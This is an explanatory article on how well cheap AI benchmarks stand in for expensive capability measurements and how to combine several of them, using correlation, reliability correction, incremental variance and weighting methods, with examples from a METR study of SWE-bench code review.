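# How Much of an AI Model's Capability a Cheap Evaluation Captures, and How to Combine Several Evaluations

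## What the correlation between a cheap test and a capability tells you

An evaluation measures what an AI model can do. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a program can mark, so a new model has a score soon after its release. People usually want to know things that cost far more to measure, such as whether a model's code would be good enough to use in a working software project, or whether its advice would help a novice in a laboratory. Measuring these takes paid experts or volunteers and a good deal of time. Evaluators therefore run the cheap test and use its score as a stand-in for the expensive result. Psychologists have done the same with people for more than a century, and they developed most of the statistics for judging how good a stand-in is.

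A benchmark result is a stand-in for a capability, but AI researchers mostly report the two as if they were the same thing, as Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, and much less about how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

The *proxy* is the cheap evaluation whose score someone uses in place of a more expensive measurement. The *target* is that more expensive measurement, or the capability it measures. Expensive measurements have errors too, and a model's *true capability* is the score it would get on the target without those errors.

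METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) includes all of these. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took code that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The proxy is the benchmark's grader, which runs automated tests on the code and passes or fails it. For the target, METR paid four maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 AI-written changes and decide whether they would merge them, meaning accept them into the project. The maintainers were not perfectly consistent, accepting only about 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. True capability here would be something like a model's acceptance rate if a great many maintainers reviewed every change.

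### Variance, correlation and the share explained

The statistics used to assess proxies are based on differences between models. Suppose five models each have a pass rate on a proxy and on a target.

| Model | Proxy (%) | Target (%) | Target predicted from proxy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 14 | +6 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 22 | −12 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 38 | −8 |
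| E | 80 | 50 | 46 | +4 |

The average target score is 30. The *variance*, which is the average squared distance from that average, is 200. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 14 points.

*Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) calculates the *correlation*, r, by converting each score to the number of standard deviations above or below that test's average, multiplying each model's two converted scores together, and averaging the products. If models that score high on one test also score high on the other, most products are positive and r approaches 1. If the tests have no linear relation, r is 0. For the five models, r is 0.8.

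The best straight line for predicting the target from the proxy is 30 + 0.8 × (proxy score − 60) for these numbers. The last two columns give its predictions and their errors. The average squared error is 72. Guessing 30 for every model, without using the proxy, would give an average squared error of 200, so the line leaves 72/200 = 0.36 of the variance unexplained and explains the other 0.64. That 0.64 is r², the square of the correlation, and is called the *share explained*. It is a proportion, but Abdi (2022) warns against reading the correlation itself as one.

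A *rank correlation* is the same calculation applied to the models' ranks (first, second, third) instead of their scores. It is useful when nobody is sure of the right scale. Suppose five models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a proxy and can handle jobs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. The rank correlation is 1, but the ordinary r is 0.93, so the share of variance explained is 0.87. If we measure the jobs in doublings instead of hours, r is also 1. The share therefore depends on the scale used to record the scores.

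### What r = 0.8 buys

A share of 0.64 is hard to picture. *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, a paper on job testing, acknowledges that squaring the correlation does little to explain it to a non-technical audience. It is better to ask what someone could do with the proxy.

A test that has correlation r with the target can be used to predict how a single model will do on the target. The standard deviation of the prediction error falls to √(1 − r²) of what it would be without the test, which is 0.6 when r = 0.8. If target scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a 95% prediction interval shrinks from about ±39 points to about ±24. This 40% reduction is much smaller than the 64% of variance the test explains (r²), because variance is in squared units. Piaget-Rossel and Rousson (2024), in *On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction*,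 compare quoting the variance explained to calculating the share of a budget spent on rent in squared dollars. At r = 0.5 the interval narrows by only 13%, and halving it takes r = 0.87. Their example is Karl Pearson's data on the heights of 1,078 English fathers and sons, where r is 0.50. The 95% prediction interval for a son's height is 156 to 181 cm if his father is 160 cm tall, and 167 to 191 cm if his father is 180 cm tall.

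Ranking models is easier than predicting their scores. If scores on both tests are normally distributed, the chance that the proxy puts two randomly chosen models in the right order is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, a formula that Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, takes from a 1994 paper by Dunlap. For r = 0.8 it gives 80%, and the proxy also orders eight of the ten pairs among the five invented models correctly. This is less impressive than it looks, because a coin toss would get 50%. The formula also assumes models drawn at random, while the models people compare are often close together. Under the same assumptions, two models a quarter of a standard deviation apart on the proxy are in the right order only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for two models two standard deviations apart.

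The correlation r also measures how well a proxy works for picking the best model from a group. The best of ten models is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in capability, so choosing with a perfect test would gain that much over choosing at random. Choosing with a proxy with r = 0.8 gains 0.8 times as much, or 1.23, because a model that scores z standard deviations above average on the proxy is, on average, r × z above average in capability. Brogden (1949), in *A new coefficient*, recalls having shown in earlier work that r, unsquared, can be read as a direct index of how well a test selects, as long as the relation is a straight line and the two sets of scores have similar distributions. A benchmark near its ceiling breaks both conditions. If six of the ten models score 99%, you can't use the proxy to choose among them, whatever r was across the whole set.

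| r | Share explained | Cut in prediction error | Random pair in right order | Gain from picking best of ten (perfect test: 1.54) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 13% | 67% | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 29% | 75% | 1.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 40% | 80% | 1.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 56% | 86% | 1.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 69% | 90% | 1.46 |

All the figures in a row describe the same proxy, so someone promoting a benchmark can choose the most flattering one. The choice should depend on how the proxy will be used. A developer choosing which of ten versions of a model to ship can look at the last column. An evaluator judging whether a particular model has crossed a danger threshold is making an individual prediction, so the relevant column is the cut in prediction error, which is the least flattering for any r below 1.

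### Ranking is not level

An r² of 0.64 means that the proxy accounts for 64% of the variance in capability across a set of models. A single model has no variance, so the figure is not the share of one model's capability that the proxy captures. r² also depends on which models are in the set, as well as on the test. The same proxy will usually have a higher r across models of very unequal ability than across models of similar ability.

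The share also doesn't measure how far proxy scores are above or below target scores. Every invented model in the table scores higher on the proxy than on the target, by 20 points for A and C and by 40 for B and D. Adding ten points to every proxy score would leave r at 0.8, because r doesn't change when all the scores shift by a constant or are converted to different units. A proxy could correlate at 0.95 with the target and still overstate every model's score by at least 30 points.

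Something like this happened with SWE-bench Verified. METR found that the automated grader's pass rates were on average 35 percentage points higher than the rates at which maintainers would merge the same changes. The gap was still about 24 points after METR allowed for the maintainers' own inconsistency by dividing their merge rates by 68%, the rate at which they accepted human work. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. This undermines the naive reading that a score of 60% means a model can resolve 60% of real problems, though METR says it does not conclude that the benchmark is useless for comparing models.

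A constant gap is harmless because anyone who knows its size can subtract it. But METR's data suggest that the gap varies between models. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study, and automated tests don't measure code quality, so the grader overrates some models more than others. Unlike a constant gap, this kind of error lowers r. The gap may also have been growing, since merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than grader scores. The evidence for that growth is weak, because it rests on five models and mostly disappears when METR keeps only those that were the best available at their release.

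### When to square, and when not to

Here, *validity* means the correlation between a proxy's scores and true capability across a stated set of models. Its square is the share of the variance in true capability that the proxy explains. Nobody observes true capability, so an evaluator can only compute the correlation between two sets of scores, both of which contain errors. Whether to square that correlation depends on what the second set is.

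Suppose two benchmarks test the same capability, each has a validity of 0.8, and their errors are independent. They correlate only because they both measure that capability, so their correlation is the product of their validities, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This is also the share of each test's variance that the capability accounts for. An evaluator who squared the correlation would get 0.41 and underestimate that share for both tests.

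Classical test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus an error that averages to zero over repetitions. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores, and so would recur if the measurement were repeated. If models solve about half the questions on a 100-question test, luck in which questions are drawn moves a model's score by around 5 points (one standard deviation). If the models' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.80. If that standard deviation is only 5 points, reliability drops to 25/(25 + 25) = 0.50, even though the test and its error are unchanged.

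A measurement's correlation with its own true score is the square root of its reliability. Provided that the target's true score is the capability of interest and that the errors are independent, the correlation between proxy and target is then the proxy's validity times the square root of the target's reliability. Rearranged and squared, this gives

share explained = (observed r)² / (reliability of the target).

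If the target is perfect, its reliability is 1, and dividing r² by it leaves r². If the target is a second test exactly as good as the proxy, its reliability equals the observed r, so the result is r²/r, which is r. Most real targets fit neither case.

### Correcting for a noisy target

Charles Spearman published the general correction in 1904. Errors of measurement dilute correlations, an effect that statisticians call *attenuation*, and Spearman's remedy is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

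corrected r = observed r / √(rel₁ × rel₂).

Low reliability can greatly dilute a correlation. Two measures of the same thing would correlate at only 0.65 if their reliabilities were 0.70 and 0.60. To find the reliabilities, Spearman, quoted in Del Giudice (2024), called for "two or more independent series of observations" of each quantity. For an AI evaluation, that means running it again with new questions or new graders and correlating the two sets of results.

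If a cheap test correlates at 0.6 with an expensive target whose reliability is 0.6, squaring the correlation gives 0.36, the share of the variance in models' target scores that the test captures. Much of the disagreement between the two comes from measurement error in the target. Correcting for that error alone raises the correlation to 0.6/√0.6 = 0.77. Squaring this gives 0.60, the share of the variance in the underlying capability that the test captures.

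This calculation deliberately leaves out the proxy's own reliability, because noise in the proxy will still be there when someone uses it. Noise in the target affects only the check, where it makes the proxy look worse than it is. Suppose the target is measured perfectly, the proxy has a reliability of 0.5 and the observed r is 0.6. Dividing by √0.5 gives 0.85 and a share of 0.72, which is what an infinitely long version of the proxy could achieve. Anyone who relies on the existing scores gets a share of 0.36. The larger figure can help a developer decide whether to add questions, but it overstates how much the existing test captures.

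Spearman's formula is exact for known quantities and jumpy for estimated ones. In a small simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, a study of psychological tests, the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected estimates ran from 0.38 to 1.72. No correlation can exceed 1. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a standard error for the corrected value that counts the uncertainty in the reliabilities too:

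SE² = s² / (rel₁ × rel₂) + ¼ × r² / (rel₁ × rel₂) × (s₁²/rel₁² + s₂²/rel₂²),

where r is the observed correlation, s is its standard error, and s₁ and s₂ are those of the two reliabilities.

In the case above, with twenty models (a generous number for an expensive target), the usual approximation gives the correlation of 0.6 a standard error of about 0.15. The target's reliability has the same standard error if it comes from correlating two runs over twenty models. With no correction for the proxy's own noise, rel₁ is 1 and s₁ is 0, so the formula gives the corrected correlation of 0.77 a standard error of 0.21 and a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.19. The corresponding share runs from 0.13 to the maximum of 1. The correction makes the estimate right on average, but twenty models are too few to make it precise.

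High reliability also doesn't guarantee that a test measures the right thing. *Part II: On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha* points out that classical theory divides scores into only true scores and random error, so an unintended influence that acts the same way every time is counted in the true score. Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during training, is a well-known influence of this kind on benchmarks. A model that has memorised the answers will do well on every rerun. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that benchmark as increasingly contaminated. Rerunning it would not have revealed the problem, but a different test might have, if its own questions had not leaked.

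### When proxy and target make the same mistakes

So far we have assumed that the proxy's errors are unrelated to the target's. Nimon, Zientek and Henson (2012), in *The assumption of a reliable instrument and other pitfalls to avoid*, list ordinary ways this assumption can fail: the tests take place on the same occasion, concern the same construct, or draw on the same items. In AI, the same grading model might mark both the proxy and the target and give long answers higher scores, or one badly written prompt might lower the same models' scores on both. Such *shared error* raises the correlation between the two sets of scores, and the scores alone can't distinguish it from validity.

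With shared error the observed correlation has two parts:

observed r = true r × √(rel₁ × rel₂) + error r × √((1 − rel₁) × (1 − rel₂)).

Suppose the two sets of true scores correlate at 0.7, the two sets of errors correlate at 0.5, and both reliabilities are 0.8. The observed correlation is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.66. An evaluator who knows the reliabilities but assumes independent errors divides 0.66 by 0.8, gets 0.825, and reports a share of 0.825² = 0.68, when the true share is 0.7² = 0.49.

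The shared error is hard to notice because the observed correlation of 0.66 is below the true 0.7, as attenuation would predict. When the two reliabilities are equal, the observed r is a weighted average of the true r and the error r, so it exceeds the true r only if the errors correlate more strongly than the capabilities do. Correcting for attenuation here overstates the correlation, because it scales up the shared error along with the signal. Correcting only for the target's noise also gives too high a figure. It implies that the proxy, used as it stands, explains 0.66²/0.8 = 0.54 of the variance in true capability, when it actually explains 0.49 × 0.8 = 0.39.

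Correcting a correlation for measurement error can give an impossible value above 1, as it did with data from the SAT, the US college admission test. Nimon and colleagues took average reading and writing scores from thirteen states and used long-run averages as the true scores. The observed correlation was 0.90 and the true one was 0.91, but Spearman's formula gave 1.33. The errors in reading and writing correlated at 0.84 and were also correlated with the true scores, which the two-part formula above leaves out. Under some guidelines, an analyst would lower 1.33 to 1.00, which is still further from the true correlation than the uncorrected 0.90.

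More data does not necessarily help. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, derive the same kind of result for laboratory chemistry, where one slip in preparing a sample can shift the measurements of every substance in it. They note that some errors do not cancel as the number of samples grows. In a small set of models, the errors of two tests will also correlate by chance, even if the tests have nothing in common. The standard deviation of this chance correlation is about 1/√(n − 1) for n models, which is 0.23 for twenty models.

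Shared error that repeats on every run is even worse. If leaked questions consistently raise the same models' scores on both the proxy and the target, both reliabilities come out high, so Spearman's formula barely changes the observed r, which the leak has already inflated.

If we knew the error correlation, we could easily correct for it: (0.66 − 0.10)/0.8 recovers the true correlation of 0.70. We usually don't know it, so we should try several values. For an observed correlation of 0.66 and reliabilities of 0.8, independent errors imply a share of variance of 0.68, an error correlation of 0.5 implies 0.49, and one of 0.8 implies 0.39. If the decision would change within that range, spending money on a target with fresh questions and a different grader will help more than any formula.

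## Whether the shares of several evaluations can be added

The shares can be added only if the proxies' scores are uncorrelated with each other. In that case, two proxies that each explain 30% of the variance in a capability together explain 60% of it. Good proxies for the same capability rarely meet this condition, because models that do well on one tend to do well on another. The second proxy then repeats some of the information in the first, and adding their shares counts that information twice.

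Adding the shares can give an impossible total of more than 100%. Three benchmarks with a validity of 0.7 each explain 49% of the variance, so their shares add up to 147%. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) warns of the same problem in composite indicators, the weighted averages behind many published league tables. When the components correlate, their separate shares can add up to more than 100%.

### What a second proxy adds

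The *combined share*, R², is the part of the variance in true capability that the best weighted sum of several proxies explains. For two proxies with validities r₁ and r₂, whose scores correlate at r₁₂,

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

This comes from ordinary regression. When every score is in standard-deviation units, the best weight on the first proxy is (r₁ − r₂r₁₂)/(1 − r₁₂²), and swapping r₁ and r₂ gives the weight on the second. R² is the sum of each weight times its proxy's validity. For any number of proxies, R² = vᵀC⁻¹v, where v is the vector of validities and C is the matrix of correlations among the proxies.

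Suppose both validities are 0.7, so the naive sum of the shares is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. A proxy's error here is the part of its score left after subtracting the part that correlates with capability.

| Correlation between scores (r₁₂) | Correlation between errors | R² | Added by the second proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
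| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The last column is the *incremental share*, the rise in R² when one proxy is added to those already in use. For a second proxy it equals (r₂ − r₁r₁₂)²/(1 − r₁₂²). The share depends on which proxies are already in use, so the same benchmark can explain 49% of the variance on its own but add only 1% when used after others.

Two proxies with high enough validities must correlate with each other. The lowest possible value of r₁₂ is r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)). For two validities of 0.8, this is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. At that minimum, the pair would explain all of the variance. Two proxies with validities of 0.9 must correlate at 0.62 or more.

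### Three meanings of "independent"

People call two evaluations independent when their scores are uncorrelated, when their errors are unrelated, or just when separate teams built them. These three meanings lead to quite different combined shares.

The shares can be added only if the scores are uncorrelated, which would be odd for two measures of the same thing. If each had a validity of 0.7, as in the top row of the table, their errors would have to correlate at −0.96, so one test would overrate almost exactly the models that the other underrated. Scores can be uncorrelated, however, if the target has separate parts. Suppose maintainers' decisions to merge AI-written code depended equally on whether the code works and on whether it is easy to maintain, and these two qualities were unrelated across models. A perfect test of each quality would explain half of the variance, and together they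 would explain all of it.

Unrelated errors are a more natural assumption for two tests of a single capability. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*, because the scores are unrelated among models of equal capability. Across all models they still correlate, at r₁r₂. In this case the quantity that adds is the ratio of signal to noise, r²/(1 − r²). To see why, rescale each score so that it equals capability plus an error. In units of the variance in capability, the error then has variance (1 − r²)/r². The best weighted average weights each score by the inverse of its error variance, and the inverse error variance of the average is the sum of those inverses. Call the sum S. Then

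R² = S / (1 + S).

A validity of 0.7 gives a ratio of 0.49/0.51 = 0.96. Two such proxies give S = 1.92 and R² = 0.66, a third raises R² to 0.74, and ten reach 0.91. Each added proxy raises R² by less, even though its errors are independent of the others', because less variance is left to explain.

Weak proxies are an exception, since S/(1 + S) is close to the plain sum when all the shares are small. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) uses three quick measurements to judge whether a change to a recommendation system would benefit users in the long run. In held-out checks on 307 experiments, the three correlated with the long-term effect at 0.17, 0.26 and 0.03, so their shares add up to 0.098. The best mixture correlated at 0.30, a share of 0.091. Independent errors would predict 0.094, so which assumption is right hardly matters for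 proxies this weak.

Two benchmarks may have neither property even if separate teams built them. Leaked questions or a common grading model can give them shared error, which limits how much of a model's capability any number of such tests can capture together.

### Why more tests stop helping

Take k proxies with equal validity, and suppose every pair of errors correlates at ρ. Averaging the scores leaves the capability part unchanged and reduces the error variance from σ² to σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. An average of n proxies with independent errors would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number*:

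n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ. With an error correlation of 0.5, a thousand benchmarks therefore carry no more information than two with independent errors. If each has a validity of 0.7, together they explain at most 0.66 of the variance.

| Proxies, each with validity 0.7 | R², ρ = 0 | R², ρ = 0.2 | R², ρ = 0.5 | R², ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
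| 2 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The effective number comes from work on expert advice. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, set their formula beside one that Hogarth published in 1978 for the validity of an average of k judges:

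validity of the average = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r̄)).

r̄ is the average correlation between the judges' opinions, whereas Clemen and Winkler's ρ is the correlation between their errors. The two are easy to confuse. If benchmarks each have a validity of 0.7 and their errors correlate at 0.5, their scores correlate at 0.745. Putting 0.745 into the effective-number formula instead of 0.5 implies that an unlimited number of these benchmarks is worth 1.34 benchmarks with independent errors, when the correct figure is 2.

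Hogarth's version is useful because we can compute correlations between opinions without knowing the truth. In one study Broomell and Budescu cite, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. By the formula, an average of all thirteen explains about 1.6 times as much variance as one typical forecaster, and an average of unlimited forecasters would explain 1.67 times as much. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 among medical experts and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, so an extra expert would add even less.

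However, a low correlation between tests is not always a good sign. In Broomell and Budescu's model, random noise in the judges' opinions also lowers the correlation between them, so an evaluator who looks for benchmarks that disagree with the existing ones may find unreliable benchmarks. The incremental share is what matters, and it depends on validity as well as correlation. Suppose an evaluator already has a proxy with a validity of 0.7. A second proxy that is equally valid but correlates with the first at 0.8 adds 0.054, while one with a validity of only 0.5 but independent errors adds 0.074.

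### Dividing the credit

People who combine several tests often want to know how much of the result is due to each. The pair with validities of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.8 explains 0.544 of the variance. Dropping either test would lose the 0.054 that is unique to it. The other 0.436 is *overlap*, which either test would explain without the other. No calculation on the scores can establish which test the overlap belongs to.

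A common solution is to average over orders. List every order in which someone could add the proxies, note each proxy's incremental share in each order, and take its average. With p proxies, the credit for proxy i is

creditᵢ = Σ [|A|! (p − |A| − 1)! / p!] × [R²(A with i) − R²(A)],

where the sum runs over every set A of the other proxies, and |A| is the number of proxies in the set. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, trace the method to a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, after which several fields rediscovered it under other names. It is the same rule that Lloyd Shapley had proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition, so the results usually go by the name of Shapley values. They always sum to R².

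*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) shows that with two proxies, the rule splits the overlap equally. Each proxy in the pair above gets a credit of 0.272. Two proxies with validities of 0.7 and 0.5 and independent errors have a joint R² of 0.564. The stronger proxy explains 0.490 of the variance if it is entered first and adds 0.314 if it is entered second, so its credit is the average of the two, 0.402. The weaker one explains 0.250 or adds 0.074, for a credit of 0.162.

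This way of dividing credit can be unfair when the set contains duplicates. Adding an exact copy of the stronger benchmark leaves R² at 0.564, because the copy contains no new information. But the weaker benchmark now comes after the stronger one or its copy in two-thirds of the orders, so its credit falls from 0.162 to 0.133. Anyone who publishes near-copies of a benchmark can therefore reduce the credit of its competitors.

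Averaging over orders also gives credit to tests that contribute nothing. Suppose a benchmark has validity 0.7, and a shorter imitation correlates with it at 0.8 and has validity 0.56. Because 0.56 = 0.7 × 0.8, the imitation's incremental share and best weight are both zero. The Shapley rule still gives it 0.157 and leaves the benchmark with 0.333. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) describes a rival rule, proportional marginal variance decomposition, which gives no credit to any predictor with a weight of zero, so the benchmark would get the full 0.49. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) defends the Shapley rule for explanatory work because a predictor with a zero weight may still be a cause of the outcome. It also finds that the rival rule has wider confidence intervals when predictors correlate, and notes that a US patent covers the software.

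A third method, Johnson's relative weights, replaces the proxies with the closest possible set of uncorrelated variables. It gives each new variable credit equal to its squared correlation with the target, then divides that credit among the proxies according to how strongly they correlate with that variable. *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* (Chang and Chen, 2025) treats this method as a fast approximation to the Shapley rule, which needs a separate regression for every subset of proxies. The two methods give the same results for two proxies and generally differ for three or more.

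Grömping notes that there is a simple and unique way to divide the explained variance among predictors only when they are uncorrelated. Evaluators can usually avoid this problem by asking a narrower question. They need the incremental shares to decide which test to drop, and each proxy's own r² to choose a single test to run. The order-averaged credit doesn't help with either decision, though it may be a reasonable way to divide credit among the tests.

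### A test with no validity can still help

Sometimes the combined share is larger than the sum of the separate shares. Suppose a grading model gives higher marks to longer answers. The benchmark score has a validity of 0.7, average answer length is unrelated to capability and so has a validity of 0, and the two correlate at 0.5. The formula gives R² = 0.49/0.75 = 0.65, although the separate shares sum to only 0.49.

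Length accounts for 0.25 of the variance in benchmark scores, and all of that is error. Subtracting it leaves 0.75 of the variance, which still includes all 0.49 of the signal. The best weights are 0.93 on the benchmark and −0.47 on length, so the combination marks down models that write at length. Psychologists call a variable like length a *suppressor*. The overlap, which is the sum of the separate shares minus R², is now −0.16, and the usual picture of two overlapping circles cannot show a negative overlap.

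An evaluator who screens candidate tests by their separate correlations with the target would discard the length measure. But a suppressor is useful only if its negative weight is about right. Adding length to the benchmark with an equal *positive* weight would reduce the share from 0.49 to 0.16. And with few models, negative weights often appear by chance.

### Choosing weights when there are few models

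So far the correlations have been exact, but in practice they are estimated from the models that have been measured on the expensive target. Regression picks the weights that fit those models best, so it also fits chance patterns in their scores. If p proxies are pure noise and there are n models, the expected R² is p/(n − 1). Five such proxies on 14 models therefore have an expected R² of 5/13, or 0.38. If the scores are normally distributed, R² will exceed 0.70 about one time in twenty.

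The usual correction is *adjusted R²*, 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1), which turns an observed 0.70 into 0.51 in this case. But it estimates what the best possible weights would achieve, and the fitted weights will do worse than that on new models. For example, if five proxies have validities of 0.7 and error correlations of 0.5, the true R² is 0.62. A regression on all five, fitted to 14 models, will show an R² of about 0.76. Standard results for normally distributed data imply that its predictions for new models explain only about 0.29 of the variance. A regression on one proxy would explain 0.40, and a regression on the plain average of the five would explain 0.55. The regression on all five needs about 20 models to predict better than the regression on one.

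*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, compared fitted weights with equal weights on real data. Equal weighting means converting every predictor to standard-deviation units, giving each the sign common sense suggests, and adding them up. The last three columns give correlations with the outcome.

| Outcome | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
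|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Fitted weights predicted clearly better than equal weights in the sample of 861 patients, but worse in both smaller samples. Dawes concluded that regression needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor before it beats equal weights. Five benchmarks would therefore require 75 to 100 models with scores on the expensive target, and METR's study of merge decisions had five models.

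Equal weights do well because small departures from the best weights reduce accuracy only slightly. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", a term he borrowed. If X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.8, as two benchmarks might, the two sums correlate at 0.98, so it makes little difference which one counts double. But equal weights can do badly when one test is much more valid than the other. With validities of 0.9 and 0.3 and independent errors, equal weights explain 0.57 of the variance in capability, while the best combination and the better test alone each explain about 0.81.

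Economists came to much the same conclusion by another route. Bates and Granger proposed in 1969 that people with two unbiased forecasts of the same quantity should average them with whatever weights make the error variance smallest. If the error standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂ and the errors correlate at ρ, the weight on the first forecast is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂),

and the second gets 1 − w. To use the formula for AI evaluations, someone must first convert each proxy score into a prediction on the target's scale. If the errors are uncorrelated, each forecast's weight is proportional to one over its error variance. But if ρ exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, the worse forecast gets a negative weight. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.6, for instance, the weights are 1.08 and −0.08.

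These weights are optimal if the variances and correlation are known, but a simple average often beats them in practice. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, explains this by treating the weight as an uncertain estimate. If the estimated weight w is independent of the new forecasts y₁ and y₂, its uncertainty adds var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂) to the error variance of the combination. Suppose the error standard deviations are 1 and 1.2 and the errors correlate at 0.5. The ideal weight on the first forecast is 0.68, which gives an error variance of 0.87, while equal weights give 0.91. By the paper's formula, an estimated weight needs about 24 past cases to do as well as equal weights, even though there is only one weight to estimate.

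*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of this literature, recommends two options when data are short. One is the simple average. The other, also from Bates and Granger, weights forecasts by their past accuracy and ignores the correlations between their errors. Several large comparisons found that ignoring the correlations worked better than estimating them. The review also covers *shrinkage*, which moves the fitted weights part of the way towards equality, and moves them further when there are fewer data. A version by Diebold and Shin first sets some weights to zero and then shrinks the rest towards each other. Other studies in the review found that forbidding negative weights was enough to make regression at least as accurate as the simple average.

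| Weights | Best when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted by regression | There are 15–20 or more models per proxy, or a known suppressor | Fitting luck |
| Equal | There are few models, and the proxies are similarly good | One proxy is much better than the rest |
| By accuracy, ignoring correlations | There are few models, and the proxies clearly differ in quality | Near-copies count several times |
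| Shrunk towards equal | The number of models is in between | Pulling too hard or too little |

For a typical AI evaluation, with a dozen or two models and a handful of benchmarks, the middle two rows are the sensible place to start. Regression weights also go out of date if new models differ from those used to fit them, and the review finds that such changes hurt elaborate schemes more than simple averages.

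The best weights also depend on how noisy each proxy is. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that as their experiments grew, the best mixture shifted towards measurements that were noisier but more closely aligned with the long-term outcome. By the same logic, a difficult 30-question benchmark might deserve little weight, but much more if it were extended to 300 questions. They also had to remove noise that the proxies and the outcome shared, because the errors in many of their candidate measurements correlated at about 0.6 with the errors in the outcome. Otherwise, the weights would have favoured proxies for sharing the outcome's errors.

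### When only the separate shares are known

Papers often report how well each benchmark predicts some target but not how the benchmarks correlate with each other. The combined share is at least as large as the largest separate share, because the weights on the other benchmarks can be set to zero. Without the correlations, the separate shares set no useful upper limit. For example, two benchmarks that each explain 0.49 of the target's variance could together explain anything from 0.49 to 1.

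The range is much narrower if no pair of errors is negatively correlated and no proxy gets a negative weight. The combined share then can't exceed S/(1 + S), the figure for independent errors. Two proxies that each explain 0.49 would together explain between 0.49 and 0.66, and five would explain between 0.49 and 0.83. Proxies for different parts of a target violate the first condition, and suppressors violate the second.

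Someone who distrusts even these assumptions may do best to use one test. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) proves a similar result for decisions. In its example, a health agency must decide which patients get a Covid drug, and each patient is equally likely to have Covid or flu. Coughs are more common with Covid and fevers with flu, but nobody has studied how often the two symptoms occur together. Treating everyone who coughs guarantees an average benefit of 8.5 units, and treating everyone without a fever guarantees 6.5. No rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5. The proof covers choices between two actions when the world has two possible states. With more actions, the best guarantee may use several sources, each for the comparison it is best at.

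This much caution is usually unnecessary for AI benchmarks, because the missing correlations can be found without running the expensive target evaluation. An evaluator can run the benchmarks on a hundred models and calculate every r₁₂ from the scores. These models should vary in ability about as much as those used to calculate the validities, because combining figures from mismatched sets can give an impossible R² above 1. For example, two validities of 0.8 from one set and a correlation of 0.2 from another give an R² of 1.07.

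## A small set of questions standing in for a larger test

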